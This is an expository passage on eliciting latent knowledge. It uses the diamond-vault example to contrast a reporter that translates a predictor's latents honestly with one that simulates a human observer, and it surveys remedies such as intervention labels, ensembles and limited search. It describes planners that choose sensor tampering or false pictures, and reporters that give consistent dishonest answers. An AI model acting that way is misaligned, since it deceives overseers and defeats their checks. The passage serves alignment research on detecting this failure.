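In the drawer experiment, the simulator recorded which drawer had opened. Christiano and colleagues consider what happens when nobody can check the outcome. In their example of a diamond kept in a vault, a planner searches for action sequences whose predicted camera videos people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture.

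The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the resulting video. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's latents and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes that people understand well enough to label correctly.

Two different reporters fit those labels. Let $z$ be the predictor's latent and $v(z)$ the video it predicts. The direct translator computes $D(z)$, using the parts of $z$ that encode where the diamond is. The human simulator computes $H(v(z))$, which is what a person would conclude from watching the video.

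| Scene | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, undetectable tampering | In the room | Gone | In the room |

Training uses scenes like the first three, in which both reporters are always right, so they have the same loss however many such scenes are added. Adding the last scene with a human label would be worse, because it would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this: if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator.

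The difference between the two reporters becomes dangerous when a planner uses one to search for actions. Suppose the best real defence keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.97, while a false picture convinces observers that it is safe with probability 0.999. A planner that relies on the human simulator will choose the false picture. Higher average accuracy on ordinary scenes would not help, because the human simulator is already perfect on those.

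### Why captions may favour the human simulator

A caption records what someone saw in a picture, so a model trained on captions also learns observers' mistakes. If a photograph of a diamond covers the camera lens, the caption will probably mention a diamond, and the model lowers its loss by predicting a diamond too.

Contrastive training makes the problem worse by removing from the latent whatever captions leave out. Any encoder that receives only the camera image must also give identical images identical latents, even if the scenes differ outside the camera's view. A text–image score or a vision-language judge that receives only predicted frames therefore cannot be a direct translator. A reporter could reveal the tampering only if it had access to the predictor's own latents.

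Text training could still help by making translation simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters, because the direct translator only has to locate the relevant latents, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. They objected that translation could become the more complex of the two in a large predictor with unfamiliar concepts. Text training should bring some latents closer to human concepts, which simplifies the translator. But it also trains the network to predict what people would say about a scene, so the simulator has less to add. The hidden-weight test described earlier could show which effect is stronger for a particular concept.

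Besides captions, text includes books and news reports that describe forged paintings and doctored videos, so a language model can learn what a misleading picture is. An overseer can then search for that concept in the latents, but a reporter trained on observers' labels may still not use it.

### Labels from interventions

One reply is to label scenes by what someone did instead of what an observer saw. A person who secretly removes the diamond knows that it is gone, even if the video looks normal, so their labels would contradict those of a model that imitates ordinary observers. The answers in *Semantic World Models* also don't depend on what an observer saw, because they are based on a simulator.

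Christiano and colleagues answer that training could then produce a simulator of a more careful observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of exploiting. An ordinary observer checks a few and misses the one the operator used, but a reporter that checks all hundred gets every label right. This reporter fails only when the planner exploits something people don't understand, such as an obscure fault in the camera's transistors.

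For a robot handling cups, interventions could probably cover most of the ways a scene misleads a camera, so this reply is good. It becomes weaker as the planner learns things the labelers don't know. AI assistants could help them understand more, but this might take far more computation than training the original predictor. The labelers could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, but that model might have no entry for "diamond", which brings back the original problem.

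### Several readouts, and asking when they disagree

Averaging several readouts helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier calculation with error variance 4, averaging four readouts reduces the variance to 1 and raises the winner's true value from 1.4 to 2.3. But if 3 of the 4 units of variance come from an error that all the readouts share, averaging any number of them raises the value to at most 1.6. Shared errors are likely when readouts are trained on similar data. Robometer and the *RoboReward* judge both gave wrong-drawer failures above-average scores, so averaging their scores would not have fixed the reward.

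The system can also use disagreement between readouts to decide when to ask a person. This is useful when at least one readout is right and the person can learn something the camera doesn't show, such as by walking into the vault. Someone who only watches the predicted video will give the same answer as the human simulator. If every readout is a human simulator, they will all agree and the system won't ask anyone.

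Overseers can also look for inconsistencies across scenes. If a reporter reports tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the signs happen to be hidden, it may be simulating an observer. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could learn to make its dishonest answers consistent, though this might take so much computation that honest answers become the easier solution. A related proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator tends to give the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could vary its answers without being more honest by using the predictor's latents as a source of randomness to pick one of the explanations that fit the video.

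### Limiting the search

Searching less reduces exploitation but also misses good plans. With normal errors of variance 4, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 lowers the chosen candidate's expected value from 1.4 to 0.7. On the Wall task, stopping at the best round gave 56% success, compared with the 76% that Tian and colleagues achieved by checking the plans. In the drawer task, gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Limiting the search is most useful when the errors are heavy-tailed, or as a precaution when the error distribution is unknown.

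### Can ontology identification be automated?

An automated method would find the human concept using only a predictor and some labelled examples. Alignment researchers disagree about whether any such method could be guaranteed to work.

The sceptical argument starts with a hypothetical method that takes correct labels for a set of easy cases and finds a readout that never outputs "yes" when the truth is "no". The readout also correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The developers can then add the new cases to the training set and run the method again. Each readout's "yes" is always right, so they can safely combine all the readouts. If the process never gets stuck, the combined readout is eventually correct in every case.

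It would be surprising if a method could learn from a few easy labels how a concept applies to unusual cases. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The organs would all work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food, though a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To exclude the mirrored dog from "healthy", the method's readout would have to reflect what people want for their dogs, which the easy labels do not specify. Sceptics conclude that such a method is probably impossible, although they have not proved it.

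Critics reply that the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the process never gets stuck. For that to hold, the predictor must compute something close to the right answer at every stage, even when the question itself is unclear. A real method might stop at a smaller set of cases and still be useful. The readout could output "unclear" for the mirrored dog, and the planner could choose a plan with a clear outcome. This reply is persuasive for everyday robots, because there is nearly always an ordinary way to put a cup on a shelf.

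The requirement that "yes" is never wrong is harder to relax. If each round had a 1% chance of allowing a false "yes", fifty rounds would have about a 40% chance of allowing at least one. A planner searching among the approved futures would then choose a wrongly approved one whenever it scored best.
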